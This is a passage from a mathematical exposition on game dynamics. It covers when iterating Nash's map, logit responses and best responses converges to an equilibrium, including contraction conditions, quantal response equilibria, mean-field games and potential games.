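so x is exactly 0. Player 2 shifts further, to y = −2a/(1 + 2a). Two steps have made a quarter turn and changed the distance from a to 2a/(1 + 2a). By symmetry the next quarter turn does the same.

The distance stays the same when 2a/(1 + 2a) = a, which means a = 1/2. Every other positive a approaches 1/2, because each quarter turn halves the difference between 1/a and 2. In the table, 1/a is 5, then 3.5, 2.75, 2.375 and 2.1875. The limit is a cycle of eight profiles:

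(3/4, 1/2), (3/4, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 2/3), (1/2, 3/4), (2/3, 3/4).

The players began at a 0.2-equilibrium, but following Nash's map leads them into a cycle of 0.5-equilibria. At each point in the cycle, the larger of the two players' regrets is exactly 1/2.

Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, credits a separate 2007 paper by Becker and colleagues with this orbit of period eight and calls it semistable, meaning that it attracts from one side only. Where the orbit crosses the axes, every two steps an iterate slightly behind it in the clockwise rotation closes four ninths of the gap, while the lead of an iterate slightly ahead grows by four ninths. The lead grows until the iterate comes up behind the next point of the orbit and settles there.

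### Smaller steps

The strategies still spiral outward if each player moves only a fraction α of the way from the current strategy to the one Nash's map gives, just as they did when the eighth-step update used smaller steps. The eigenvalues at the centre become 1 ± αi, of size √(1 + α²), which is above 1 for every positive α. With α = 0.1, the distance from the centre grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps.

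Smaller steps change where play ends up. Hofbauer studies a variant that multiplies every gain in Nash's formula by a step size h, which has the same effect as α near the centre. He reports a 2010 result by Geller, Kitchens and Misiurewicz that, for small h, the iterates approach a closed curve around the equilibrium whose radius shrinks in proportion to h.

The reason lies in the limit as h shrinks to 0, where the steps merge into a continuous motion called the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. In continuous time, play in matching pennies converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. Rahimi (2009), in *Innovative Dynamics for Bimatrix Games*, proves this with a quantity that falls along every path. In matching pennies this quantity is, up to a constant factor, r₁² + r₂², where r₁ and r₂ are the players' regrets. In its derivative, the terms that mix the two players cancel, so the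 quantity falls at the rate 2(r₁³ + r₂³), which is zero only at the equilibrium.

A player who moves in steps of size h follows a straight line where the continuous path curves, and so overshoots. Near the centre the regrets are about |x| and |y|, so at distance r the sum of their squares is about r², and the overshoot adds about h²r² to it per step. The inward pull, averaged over a full turn, removes about 2h · 8r³/(3π) per step. Close to the equilibrium r³ is much smaller than r², so the overshoot is larger than the pull, and further out the pull is larger. They are equal at r = 3πh/16, the radius that Hofbauer gives.

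With h = 0.1, this puts the curve about 0.03 from the equilibrium, measured in p and q, and no player's regret on it exceeds about 0.06. Small steps are therefore enough to reach a rough equilibrium of this game, though the players' strategies never stop moving.

### Chicken, and starts that are too symmetric

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver receives −1 and the other receives 1. Each receives 0 if both swerve and −2 if they crash. Against an opponent who goes straight with probability q, the expected payoff from going straight is 1 − 2q higher than from swerving, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game has three equilibria. Exactly one driver swerves in two of them, and in the third, (1/2, 1/2), each driver goes straight with probability 1/2.

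With p and q now the probabilities of going straight, and x and y defined as before, Nash's map near the mixed equilibrium is x′ = x − y/2, y′ = y − x/2. Equal deviations halve at each step, while deviations equal in size but opposite in sign grow by half, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle. The coordination game behaves like chicken because Nash's map depends only on payoff differences, and renaming one driver's actions turns a game in which the drivers want to match into one in which they want to differ.

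Nash's formula treats the players alike and does not depend on the order in which their actions are listed. Nash used this to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. The symmetric profiles form a compact convex set that the map sends into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point in that set.

Because of the same property, two drivers who repeat the map from equal probabilities will always have equal probabilities, so they can never reach an equilibrium in which one goes straight and the other swerves. From (0.6, 0.6), both move to about 0.536, then 0.516, and on towards 1/2, where they crash a quarter of the time. Near the mixed equilibrium, a small difference between their probabilities grows by about half at each step and moves them away from that equilibrium.

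Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best responses or equilibria, but it lengthens the steps of Nash's map because the gains grow in proportion. Suppose the payoffs in chicken are 6.25 times as large and both drivers go straight with probability 0.2. Going straight then has a payoff 6.25 × 0.6 = 3.75 higher than swerving. The reciprocal of the probability of swerving rises by this amount, from 1.25 to 5, so both drivers next go straight with probability 0.8. Swerving then has a payoff 3.75 higher, and the same calculation takes both drivers back to 0.2. Hofbauer notes that large steps can produce such a cycle of length two in the hawk–dove game, the name biologists use for chicken.

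### An equilibrium that other starts never reach

The sixth example in Nash's 1951 paper is a small game with an equilibrium, (b, β), that he described as "an example of instability". Player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 chooses α or β. Both receive 1 if they play a and α, and 0 otherwise. The pair (b, β) is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still receives 0. The other equilibrium is (a, α).

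Nash did not define instability, but his map gives the word a precise meaning here. Let w be the probability of b and z the probability of β. Action a pays 1 − z more than b, and α pays 1 − w more than β, so

1/w′ = 1/w + (1 − z),  1/z′ = 1/z + (1 − w).

The map leaves w = z = 1 unchanged. If each player instead starts by giving the better action a probability of 0.01, that probability roughly doubles at each step at first. The probability of b and of β falls from 0.99 to 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.78, and is about 0.29 after ten steps.

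Every starting point except (b, β) leads to (a, α). The reciprocals of w and z never fall. If only one player gives the better action any probability, the other begins to do so at the next step. Once both do, each step adds at least a fixed positive amount to both reciprocals, so they grow without limit and w and z go to 0. Rahimi finds the same pattern in continuous time for games of this form, with one equilibrium attracting every path from the interior of the square.

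Both profiles solve the fixed-point equation, so the existence proof gives no reason to prefer one of them. Iteration does select between equilibria, though its choice can depend on the starting point. In Nash's fifth example, the players receive 1 and 2 at (a, α), 2 and 1 at (b, β), −1 and −4 at (a, β), and −4 and −1 at (b, α). Nash remarked that empirical tests tended towards (a, α). His map also goes there if both players begin by mixing equally, because the expected payoff is then 1 higher for a than for b and 2 higher for α than for β, and these advantages grow as play moves. But if both players start with probability 0.1 on a and α, the map leads to (b, β). Its agreement with the tests therefore depends on the assumption that people start from an even mixture.

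### Other continuous maps with the same fixed points

Nash's formula is one of many continuous rules whose fixed points are the Nash equilibria. Geanakoplos (2003), in *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer*, replaces optimisation with "satisficing improvement", in which players move to a better strategy but not necessarily the best. Becker and Chakrabarti (2005), in *Satisficing behavior, Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium*, also use better responses, and their proof covers finite games and games with a continuum of actions, provided that payoffs are continuous and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own action. A payoff is quasi-concave if the actions that earn at least any given amount form a convex set.

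One way to turn the idea into a formula is to charge players for moving. Each player chooses the strategy z that maximises

u_i(z, x_−i) − ‖z − x_i‖²,

the payoff minus the squared distance from the current strategy. The penalty makes the maximiser unique, and it varies continuously with x. At an equilibrium, moving brings no gain and costs something, so every player stays put. If some strategy would pay a player G more, moving a small fraction t of the way towards it gains tG and costs only a multiple of t², so for small t the move is worthwhile and the profile is not a fixed point. The fixed points are again exactly the equilibria.

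In matching pennies this rule gives x′ = x + y and y′ = y − x, cut off at −1 and 1. It has the same fixed point as Nash's map, the centre, and the same Jacobian there, but it is exactly linear until play reaches the edge of the square, so nothing slows the spiral. From (0.6, 0.5), play reaches the edge at the sixth step. It then cycles through the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides, and at each corner the loser has a regret of 2. Nash's map stays on a cycle where the larger regret is 1/2.

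Two maps with the same fixed points can also converge to different ones. Suppose each player earns 1 for playing B against A and 0 otherwise. Any profile in which at least one player is certain to play B is an equilibrium. Let x and y now be the probabilities with which the two players choose A, starting at 0.6 and 0.4. Nash's map divides both by 1 + xy at every step, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2 as both go to 0. Rahimi compares Nash's rule with the pairwise difference dynamics, which M. J. Smith introduced to study traffic congestion. Under Smith's rule, probability moves from a worse action to a better one at a rate equal to the payoff difference times the worse action's probability. In this game, a unit step subtracts xy from both probabilities, so their difference stays at 0.2 and play converges to x = 0.2 and y = 0.

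Maps with the same fixed points can therefore behave differently when iterated, and a map that suffices to prove that an equilibrium exists may be a poor way to find one. In matching pennies, the map that sends every profile to (1/2, 1/2) is continuous, has the same fixed point as Nash's map and reaches it in one step. But writing down that map requires knowing the equilibrium, whereas Nash's formula requires only the payoffs.

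## Contraction: the condition under which every start converges

Nash's map has exactly the right fixed points, but players who repeat it in matching pennies never settle. One property of an update map rules this out. A map F is a contraction if there is a number K below 1 such that

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. If play starts from two different profiles, each round multiplies the distance between the two paths by K or less, so both paths end up in the same place.

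### Banach's theorem

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction from a nonempty closed set to itself has exactly one fixed point, and that its iterates converge to that point from every start. The strategy space of a finite game is closed, so the theorem applies to any contraction from that space to itself. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Banach's does not require the set to be bounded or convex.

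For the proof, take any start x₀ and let s be the length of the first step, from x₀ to x₁. Each later step is at most K times as long as the one before, so the step from x_t to x_{t+1} has length at most K^t s. Even if all the steps after time t pointed in the same direction, together they would cover at most

K^t s (1 + K + K² + …) = K^t s / (1 − K).

This total shrinks to 0 as t grows, so the iterates get arbitrarily close to one another and converge to a point x*, which lies in the set because the set is closed. A contraction is continuous, so x* is a fixed point. If y* were a second fixed point, the distance between x* and y* would be at most K times itself, so it would have to be 0 because K < 1.

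Applying the inequality t times to the current iterate and x* gives the error bound

‖x_t − x*‖ ≤ K^t ‖x₀ − x*‖.

Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds if K is 0.5, 66 if K is 0.9 and 688 if K is 0.99.

Someone who does not yet know x* can use the length of the last step instead, since the remaining steps are at most K, K², K³ and so on times as long:

‖x_t − x*‖ ≤ K/(1 − K) · ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖.

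The slow map x → x + 0.001(1 − x) has contraction constant K = 0.999, so a step of length 0.001 guarantees only that the new point is within 0.999 of the fixed point.

The same K must work for all pairs of points. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the map x → x + 1/x shrinks all distances, but the factor by which it shrinks them gets arbitrarily close to 1 for large x. The map has no fixed point because it always increases x.

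### The choice of distance

The distance between two profiles can be measured in different norms, such as the largest difference in any coordinate, the sum of the absolute differences, or the Euclidean length of the difference. A map may be a contraction in one norm and not in another.

Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give an example in which two players choose numbers from an interval. As long as the responses stay inside the interval, player 1's best response falls by 2 for each unit that player 2's action rises, and player 2's falls by 0.4 for each unit that player 1's rises. If player 2's action is 1 away from equilibrium, player 1's next response is 2 away, so the largest error has doubled. One round later, player 2's response to that is 0.8 away. Each player's error shrinks to 0.8 of its size over two rounds,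 although it may grow in between.

The distance no longer grows if we measure it as the larger of player 2's error and player 1's error divided by √5. Each round then multiplies it by at most √0.8, about 0.894, so the map is a contraction.

In a finite-dimensional space, any two norms differ by at most a constant factor, so iterates that converge in one norm converge to the same limit in every other. To prove convergence, it is therefore enough to find one norm in which the map contracts.

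### A test for several players

The example suggests a general method. For each pair of players i and j, let M_ij be a number such that when only player j's strategy moves, player i's response moves at most M_ij times as far. These numbers form a matrix M, whose diagonal is zero because a player's response depends only on the other players' strategies.

Suppose two profiles differ by d_j in each player j's strategy. We can change one player's strategy at a time and add up the effects, so player i's responses to the two profiles differ by at most Σ_j M_ij d_j. The update is a contraction in a suitable norm if the spectral radius of M, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1.

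To see why, let **1** be the vector of ones and set

w = **1** + M**1** + M²**1** + ….

The sum converges because the spectral radius is below 1. Every entry of w is at least 1, and Mw = w − **1**. Let the distance D between two profiles be the largest of the ratios d_i/w_i. Then each d_j is at most w_j D, so player i's responses differ by at most (Mw)_i D = (w_i − 1)D. Dividing by w_i gives (1 − 1/w_i)D, so the update is a contraction with K = 1 − 1/w_max, where w_max is the largest entry of w. In the example, w is (15, 7) and K is 14/15. This is slightly worse than 0.894, but the method works for any number of players. Su and Xu also prove the converse, that the spectral radius is below 1 if such weights exist.

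For two players, the spectral radius is √(M₁₂M₂₁), so the condition can still hold when one player reacts strongly, as long as the other reacts weakly enough. For n players who all affect each other by the same amount m, it is (n − 1)m, so each additional player makes the condition harder to meet. If influence runs only one way, so that player 1 reacts to nobody, player 2 to player 1, and player 3 to players 1 and 2, the spectral radius is 0 however strong the reactions are.

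### Why exact best responses fail the test

If every player in a finite game has a unique best response to every profile, the exact best-response rule is a contraction only if it is constant. A unique best response is pure, so the rule maps every profile to one of finitely many pure profiles. A contraction is continuous, and a continuous map from the strategy space to a finite set is constant, because otherwise it would have to jump somewhere on the line segment between two profiles with different values.

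Changing how ties are broken does not help unless some player has two actions that always give the same payoff. If no player does, the payoff difference between any two of a player's actions is a nonzero polynomial in the opponents' probabilities, and such a polynomial cannot be zero throughout any region. Every profile therefore has others arbitrarily close to it where each player's best response is unique and pure. A continuous rule must also be pure at the ties, because a limit of pure strategies is pure, so the rule is again constant.

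If the best response is constant, each player has one action that is best whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so its best-response rule is a contraction with K = 0.

Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove the same lemma in *Bench-MFG* for mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population reacts only to how the whole population is distributed. They conclude that no interesting mean-field game with finitely many states and actions is contractive. Their contractive example has two locations, a crowding penalty of at most α per period and a cost C for moving. If C exceeds α/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next period's reward relative to this one's, everyone always stays put. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 10.

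Cui and Koeppl (2021) found another obstacle in mean-field games with finitely many periods. As Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, whichever pure best response the players select, the resulting population map is either constant or has no finite Lipschitz constant K. Players with finitely many actions therefore need a smoother response for the iteration to contract.

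### The logit map

The logit map replaces the jump between actions with a gradual shift. Each player plays action a with probability

x_i′(a) = exp(λ u_i(a, x_−i)) / Σ_b exp(λ u_i(b, x_−i)),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how sharply the player responds. At λ = 0 the player gives every action the same probability. As λ grows, the mixture approaches the best response wherever that is unique. Machine-learning researchers call the function that turns the list of payoffs into these probabilities softmax.

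For λ above 0, the logit response is the only strategy that maximises expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy −Σ_a x_i(a) ln x_i(a). Entropy measures how spread out a strategy is. It is 0 for a pure strategy and ln n for an even mixture of n actions.

In matching pennies, write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 as before. The logit map becomes

x′ = tanh(λy),  y′ = −tanh(λx),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, with slope 1. The slope of tanh(λy) is therefore at most λ. If x and y each change by at most d, their next values change by at most λd, so the map is a contraction with K = λ whenever λ is below 1. Every start then leads to the equilibrium at the centre.

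The Jacobian at the centre is

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **next x** | 0 | λ |
| **next y** | −λ | 0 |

with eigenvalues iλ and −iλ. Each step turns the profile by 90 degrees and multiplies a small deviation by about λ. Above λ = 1 the centre repels. The table compares a mild response that starts as far away as possible with a sharp one that starts almost at the equilibrium.

| Round | λ = 0.5: p | λ = 0.5: q | λ = 2: p | λ = 2: q |
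|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.773 | 0.227 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.040 | 0.960 |
| 8 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

With λ = 0.5, the distance from the centre at least halves in every round, as the error bound requires. With λ = 2, play approaches a cycle of four profiles in which every probability is about 0.979 or 0.021. These profiles lie near the four corners and follow the same order as the best-response cycle. The loser's regret is about 1.87 in each round, close to the regret of 2 under pure play.

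The threshold depends on the units of payoff, because λ appears in the formula only as a multiplier of payoffs. If the players bet ten points instead of one, the map contracts only for λ below 0.1.

### How large λ may be in other games

A bound on the steepness of softmax gives a safe range of λ for any finite game. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that if no payoff changes by more than d, no probability changes by more than λd/2. Suppose that the payoffs change at rates v_b, none larger than 1 in size. An action with current probability s_a then changes its probability at the rate

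λ s_a (v_a − Σ_b s_b v_b).

The bracket is at most 2(1 − s_a) in size, because v_a differs from each of the other rates by at most 2. The whole expression is therefore at most 2λ s_a(1 − s_a), which is at most λ/2.

Nair extended the bound to all ℓp norms, including the Euclidean norm, and showed that no smaller constant works. Much of the earlier literature had assumed a constant of 1 instead of 1/2, which would halve the permitted λ.

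For two players, let R₁ be the largest total, over player 2's actions, of the absolute payoffs that player 1 could receive from a single action, and define R₂ in the same way for player 2. If none of player 2's probabilities changes by more than d, none of player 1's expected payoffs changes by more than R₁d, and none of player 1's response probabilities by more than λR₁d/2. So M₁₂ = λR₁/2 and M₂₁ = λR₂/2, and the logit map is a contraction if

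λ √(R₁R₂) < 2.

In matching pennies R₁ = R₂ = 2, and the condition is λ < 1, the exact threshold.

The weakness of this condition is that adding 100 to all payoffs makes R₁ and R₂ much larger without changing the logit map, which depends only on payoff differences. Akbaş and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that the absolute changes in a player's probabilities add up to at most λ/2 times the gap between the largest and smallest changes in the payoffs to that player's actions. Let Δ_ij be the most that player j, by switching actions, can change the advantage of one of player i's actions over another. If the absolute changes in player j's probabilities add up to d, then probability d/2 moves from some actions to others, which changes such an advantage by at most Δ_ij d/2. Hence M_ij = λΔ_ij/4, for any number of players.

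In matching pennies, player 2 can change the advantage of heads from 2 to −2, so Δ₁₂ = 4 and the threshold is again 1. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the condition based on absolute payoffs guarantees convergence for λ below 1, and the one based on advantages guarantees it for λ below 4/3. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium have size λ/√3, so nearby starts still converge for λ between 4/3 and √3 (about 1.73), where neither condition holds.

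### The price of smoothing

A fixed point of the logit map is usually not a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used such fixed points to model players who choose better actions more often but make errors, and who expect the others to do the same. They called them quantal response equilibria, or logit equilibria when the errors have the form used here. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a logit equilibrium for every λ because the logit map is continuous. They also showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, though some Nash equilibria may not be approached this way.

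A logit response maximises expected payoff plus entropy/λ. The entropy of a strategy over n actions lies between 0 and ln n, so the response's expected payoff is at most (ln n)/λ below the best possible. A logit equilibrium is therefore a (ln n)/λ-equilibrium, where n is the largest number of actions any player has.

Matching pennies doesn't show this drawback because its symmetry keeps the logit equilibrium at the centre for every λ. Suppose that player 1 gets three points instead of one when both players choose heads.

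| Asymmetric matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Heads pays player 1 an expected 6q − 2 more than tails, and player 2 an expected 2 − 4p more. The only Nash equilibrium is p = 1/2, q = 1/3. The logit equilibrium solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(6q − 2))),  q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 4p))).

Here Δ₁₂ = 6 and Δ₂₁ = 4, so the test guarantees a contraction for λ below 4/√24, about 0.82.

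| λ | Logit equilibrium (p, q) | Larger of the two regrets | Do the iterates settle there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.590, 0.455) | 0.30 | yes, from every start |
| 0.8 | (0.602, 0.419) | 0.21 | yes, from every start |
| 2 | (0.573, 0.358) | 0.10 | no, the point repels |
| 10 | (0.517, 0.334) | 0.02 | no, the point repels |

The logit equilibrium starts to repel at λ ≈ 0.85, where the larger regret is still about 0.19. Simultaneous iteration therefore fails to reach the fixed point when λ is large enough to bring that point close to the Nash equilibrium. Moving only part of the way at each step raises the threshold, and other methods trace the logit equilibrium as λ increases instead of repeating the update.

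The difference between the logit and Nash equilibria may make the logit equilibrium better at describing how people play. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads half the time however large the prize for two heads, because player 1's mixture only has to keep player 2 indifferent. In the logit equilibrium, player 1 responds to a larger prize by choosing heads more often. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from a variety of experiments.

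Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, proposed counting only attracting logit equilibria as predictions. They divided each player's payoffs by that player's maximum to make λ comparable across games. A game based on tennis has one Nash equilibrium, (0.7, 0.6), and one logit equilibrium at each λ, but iteration reaches the logit equilibrium only for λ up to about 3.7. In the hawk–dove game, or chicken, the mixed logit equilibrium is attracting until λ is about 10. Beyond that, the iterates go to one of two other logit equilibria, near the pure Nash equilibria.

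For two players with two actions each, the eigenvalues show why. They are

±λ √(D₁D₂ · p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)),

where D₁ is the change in player 1's advantage from the first action as q rises from 0 to 1, and D₂ is the same for player 2. Near a Nash equilibrium in which both players mix, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) approach positive limits as λ grows, so the eigenvalues grow without bound and the point eventually repels. Near a pure equilibrium where each player would lose by switching, these products shrink exponentially, faster than λ grows, and the point attracts.

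Zhuang and colleagues used a sequential update, in which player 2 responds to player 1's new strategy. One round multiplies a small deviation by the square of the simultaneous update's eigenvalue, so with two players both updates lose stability at the same λ. In a preliminary comparison with published experiments, they found that attracting logit equilibria predicted behaviour in certain games better than either Nash equilibria or logit equilibria in general.

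### Prices, private information and large populations

Smoothing is unnecessary when players choose from a continuum and their payoffs are curved, because the best response then moves gradually. Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, study a game in which each player sets the price of one product to maximise its revenue. Demand for product i is a_i + Σ_j b_ij p_j, where b_ii is negative. They assume that, for every product, the absolute effects of the other prices on its demand add up to at most μ|b_ii|, with μ below 1, and that its price's effects on the other products' demand satisfy the same limit. The best response is

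p_i = (a_i + Σ_{j≠i} b_ij p_j) / (2|b_ii|).

Hence M_ij = |b_ij|/(2|b_ii|), and each row of M sums to at most μ/2, so each round of simultaneous repricing at least halves the largest price error. Banach's theorem applies even though a price may be any real number.

Suppose two products each have demand equal to 10 minus their own price plus half the other's. Then μ = 0.5 and each seller's best response is 5 plus a quarter of the other's price. Starting from 0, both prices go to 5, 6.25, 6.56 and 6.64, approaching 6.67, and the error shrinks by a factor of four each time. Chen and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using a stricter assumption that also ensures a central planner's revenue has a maximum. Contraction requires only that the effects of the other prices on each product's demand add up to less than 2|b_ii|.

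Su and Xu use the interaction matrix for Bayesian games, in which each player has private information, called a type, and a strategy assigns an action to every type. Its entries are M_ij = τ_ij/σ_i, where τ_ij bounds the effect of player j's action on player i's marginal payoff, and σ_i is a lower bound on how fast that marginal payoff falls as player i's own action rises. If the spectral radius of M is below 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best responses converge to it.

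In their example, three firms choose how much to produce. The market price falls by β for each unit produced, and producing a units costs θa + ca²/2, where θ is the firm's type. Each off-diagonal entry of M is β/(2β + c), so each row sums to 2β/(2β + c), which is below 1 because c is positive. If the cost had no curvature (c = 0) and all three firms produced one unit too much, each would respond by producing one unit too little, then one too much, and so on forever.

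For mean-field games with finitely many actions, Akbaş and colleagues restore the contraction with an entropy bonus, which makes every player use a logit response. Their temperature δ corresponds to 1/λ. The condition involves three more numbers. K₁ limits how much a player's chances of moving to each state depend on the current state, the action and the population, and L₁ does the same for rewards. The third, ε, is the part of those chances that stays the same whatever the current state, the action and the population. Iteration converges from every starting population if K₁ < ε and

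δ > K₁L₁(ε + K₁) / (ε²(ε − K₁)).

For example, with K₁ = 0.1, L₁ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the temperature δ must exceed 0.6. At δ = 1.2, the contraction factor is 0.8. If K₁ is at least ε, the condition fails at every temperature, because smoothing players' choices does not weaken the population's direct effect on how everyone moves.

### Convergence without contraction

No contraction can have all three equilibria of the coordination game as fixed points. The logit map with a small λ is a contraction in that game, but its only fixed point is the even mixture, so it excludes the equilibria in which the drivers reliably keep to the same side.

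A map can converge to a unique fixed point from every start without being a contraction. Nash's map in the prisoner's dilemma does so, but its slope at the equilibrium is 1, so no norm makes it a contraction. The logit map in matching pennies also converges from every start at λ = 1, where its eigenvalues have size 1. It shrinks the distance between any two points, because two points on the tanh curve differ less in height than in horizontal position, but no single K below 1 bounds the ratio of new distance to old for all pairs.

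On a compact set, iteration converges from every start if F brings any two distinct points closer together. The distance from x to F(x) has a minimum, which must be 0, since otherwise applying F to both points would give a smaller distance. So a fixed point x* exists. The distance from the iterates to x* never increases, so it has a limit r. If r were positive, a subsequence of the iterates would converge to a point z at distance r from x*. By continuity F(z) would also be at distance r, but F must bring z closer to x*. So r is 0, and the iterates converge to x*.

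Convergence may then be very slow. In matching pennies with λ = 1, 1/x² grows by about 2/3 per round near the centre, so x takes about 15,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. With λ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough from any start.

Repeated exact best responses sometimes come close to an equilibrium even when convergence isn't guaranteed. Magnino and colleagues tested this on randomly generated mean-field games, ten of each type. In one type with 25 states and 10 actions, the final regret averaged about 0.0002. In another with 5 states and 5 actions, it averaged 1.65 and varied widely from game to game.

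## Updating at the same time or in turn

Exact best responses fail the contraction test in most finite games, but they often reach an equilibrium if players revise one at a time. The coordination game shows how much the timing matters. Suppose player 1 starts on the left and player 2 on the right.

| Round | Both revise in every round | Players alternate, player 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (left, right) | (left, right) |
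| 1 | (right, left) | (right, right) |
| 2 | (left, right) | (right, right) |
| 3 | (right, left) | (right, right) |

If two drivers start on opposite sides and both revise in every round, they swap sides forever, and each has a regret of 1 throughout. If they take turns, the first to move switches to the other's side, and neither switches again. The order only determines which side they end up on. If player 2 moves first, both end up on the left.

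### Potential games

Taking turns works here because whatever one driver gains, the other gains too, so every revision raises one shared number. A potential game has such a number even when the players' interests differ. It is a game with a function Ψ of the action profile, the potential, that records every player's gain from changing strategy alone:

u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) = Ψ(a_i′, a_−i) − Ψ(a_i, a_−i)

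for every player i, every two actions a_i and a_i′ of that player, and every combination a_−i of the others' actions. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues trace the idea to Robert Rosenthal in 1973 and its general theory to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley in 1996. They themselves write each payoff as Ψ plus a constant, which is narrower than the definition above, where the added term may depend on the other players' actions. Player i cannot influence that term, so best responses are the same either way.

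In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defecting always gains 1, so the number of defectors is a potential. In chicken, Ψ is 1 if exactly one driver goes straight and 0 otherwise. Matching pennies has no potential, because each switch in its four-step cycle gains the switching player 2, so Ψ would have to be 8 higher when play returns to the starting profile, which is impossible.

Monderer and Shapley showed that play converges in a finite potential game when players revise one at a time and each revision strictly raises the payoff of the player who makes it. Each revision raises Ψ by the amount that player gains, so play can never return to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the revisions must stop, and they stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve. Every finite potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and the proof needs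 no fixed-point theorem. The revisions don't have to be best responses, and the players may move in any order, as long as anyone who can improve eventually gets a turn.

Karelas and colleagues calculated how often pure equilibria occur in random two-player games. When each player has ten actions and both always receive the same payoff, there are about 5.3 pure equilibria on average, and players who take turns always end at one of them. Random zero-sum games of the same size have about 0.0001 on average, so turn-taking almost always ends in a cycle. In games without a potential, the order of the turns can also matter. Karelas and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that, in large games with independent payoffs, players who revise in a fixed rotation rarely reach a pure equilibrium even if one exists, while players who revise in random order reach one with high probability as the number of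 players grows.

### When revisions coincide

The proof fails when several players move at once, because Ψ measures the effect of one player's change while the others stay fixed. *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) gives a small example in which both players receive the payoff in the table, so the table is also the potential.

| Common payoff | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
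|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 0 | 2 |
| **Player 1: b** | 3 | 1 |

At (b, b), player 1 could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to a alone, and player 2 could raise theirs to 3. If both switch, they reach (a, a), where each receives 0. Each then prefers b, so they return to (b, b) and the cycle repeats. The potential falls in every second round, although each switch would raise the player's payoff if the other player kept their old action.

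A little randomness about who moves restores convergence. Suppose each driver in the coordination game independently revises with probability 2/3 in each round. If they are on different sides, there is a 4/9 chance in each round that exactly one revises, which ends the swapping. This takes 2.25 rounds on average.

The same reasoning covers every finite potential game with unique best responses. From any profile, a finite sequence of single best responses leads to an equilibrium. In each round there is a fixed positive chance that only the next player in that sequence revises, so play follows the whole sequence within L rounds with probability at least c > 0, where L and c do not depend on the profile. The chance of not reaching an equilibrium within kL rounds is therefore at most (1 − c)^k, which goes to 0 as k grows, and once play reaches an equilibrium nobody moves. *Distributed best response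 dynamics with high playing rates in potential games* treats a related case, in which players revise at random times and need time to work out their best response, so their calculations may overlap. Overlaps can lower the potential but do not prevent eventual convergence.

### Two players: two interleaved runs

With two players, a simultaneous run is two sequential runs in disguise. Let a_t and b_t be the actions of players 1 and 2 in round t, and suppose best responses are unique. Player 2's action in round 1 depends only on a₀, player 1's action in round 2 depends only on b₁, and so on. The run splits into two chains:

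a₀ → b₁ → a₂ → b₃ → …

b₀ → a₁ → b₂ → a₃ → …

In each chain the players take turns, and neither chain affects the other. The profile in any round combines one action from each.

In a finite potential game, both chains end at pure equilibria. If the first ends at (A, B) and the second at (A′, B′), play is then at (A, B′) in even rounds and at (A′, B) in odd rounds. The simultaneous run has converged if the two equilibria are the same. Otherwise it alternates forever between two profiles, each combining one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from the other. Cycles of more than two profiles are impossible. In the coordination game, the chain that starts with player 1's left stays at left and the one that starts with player 2's right stays at right, so the drivers keep swapping sides. In matching pennies, both chains follow the same loop of four best responses,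 which gives the cycle of four profiles.

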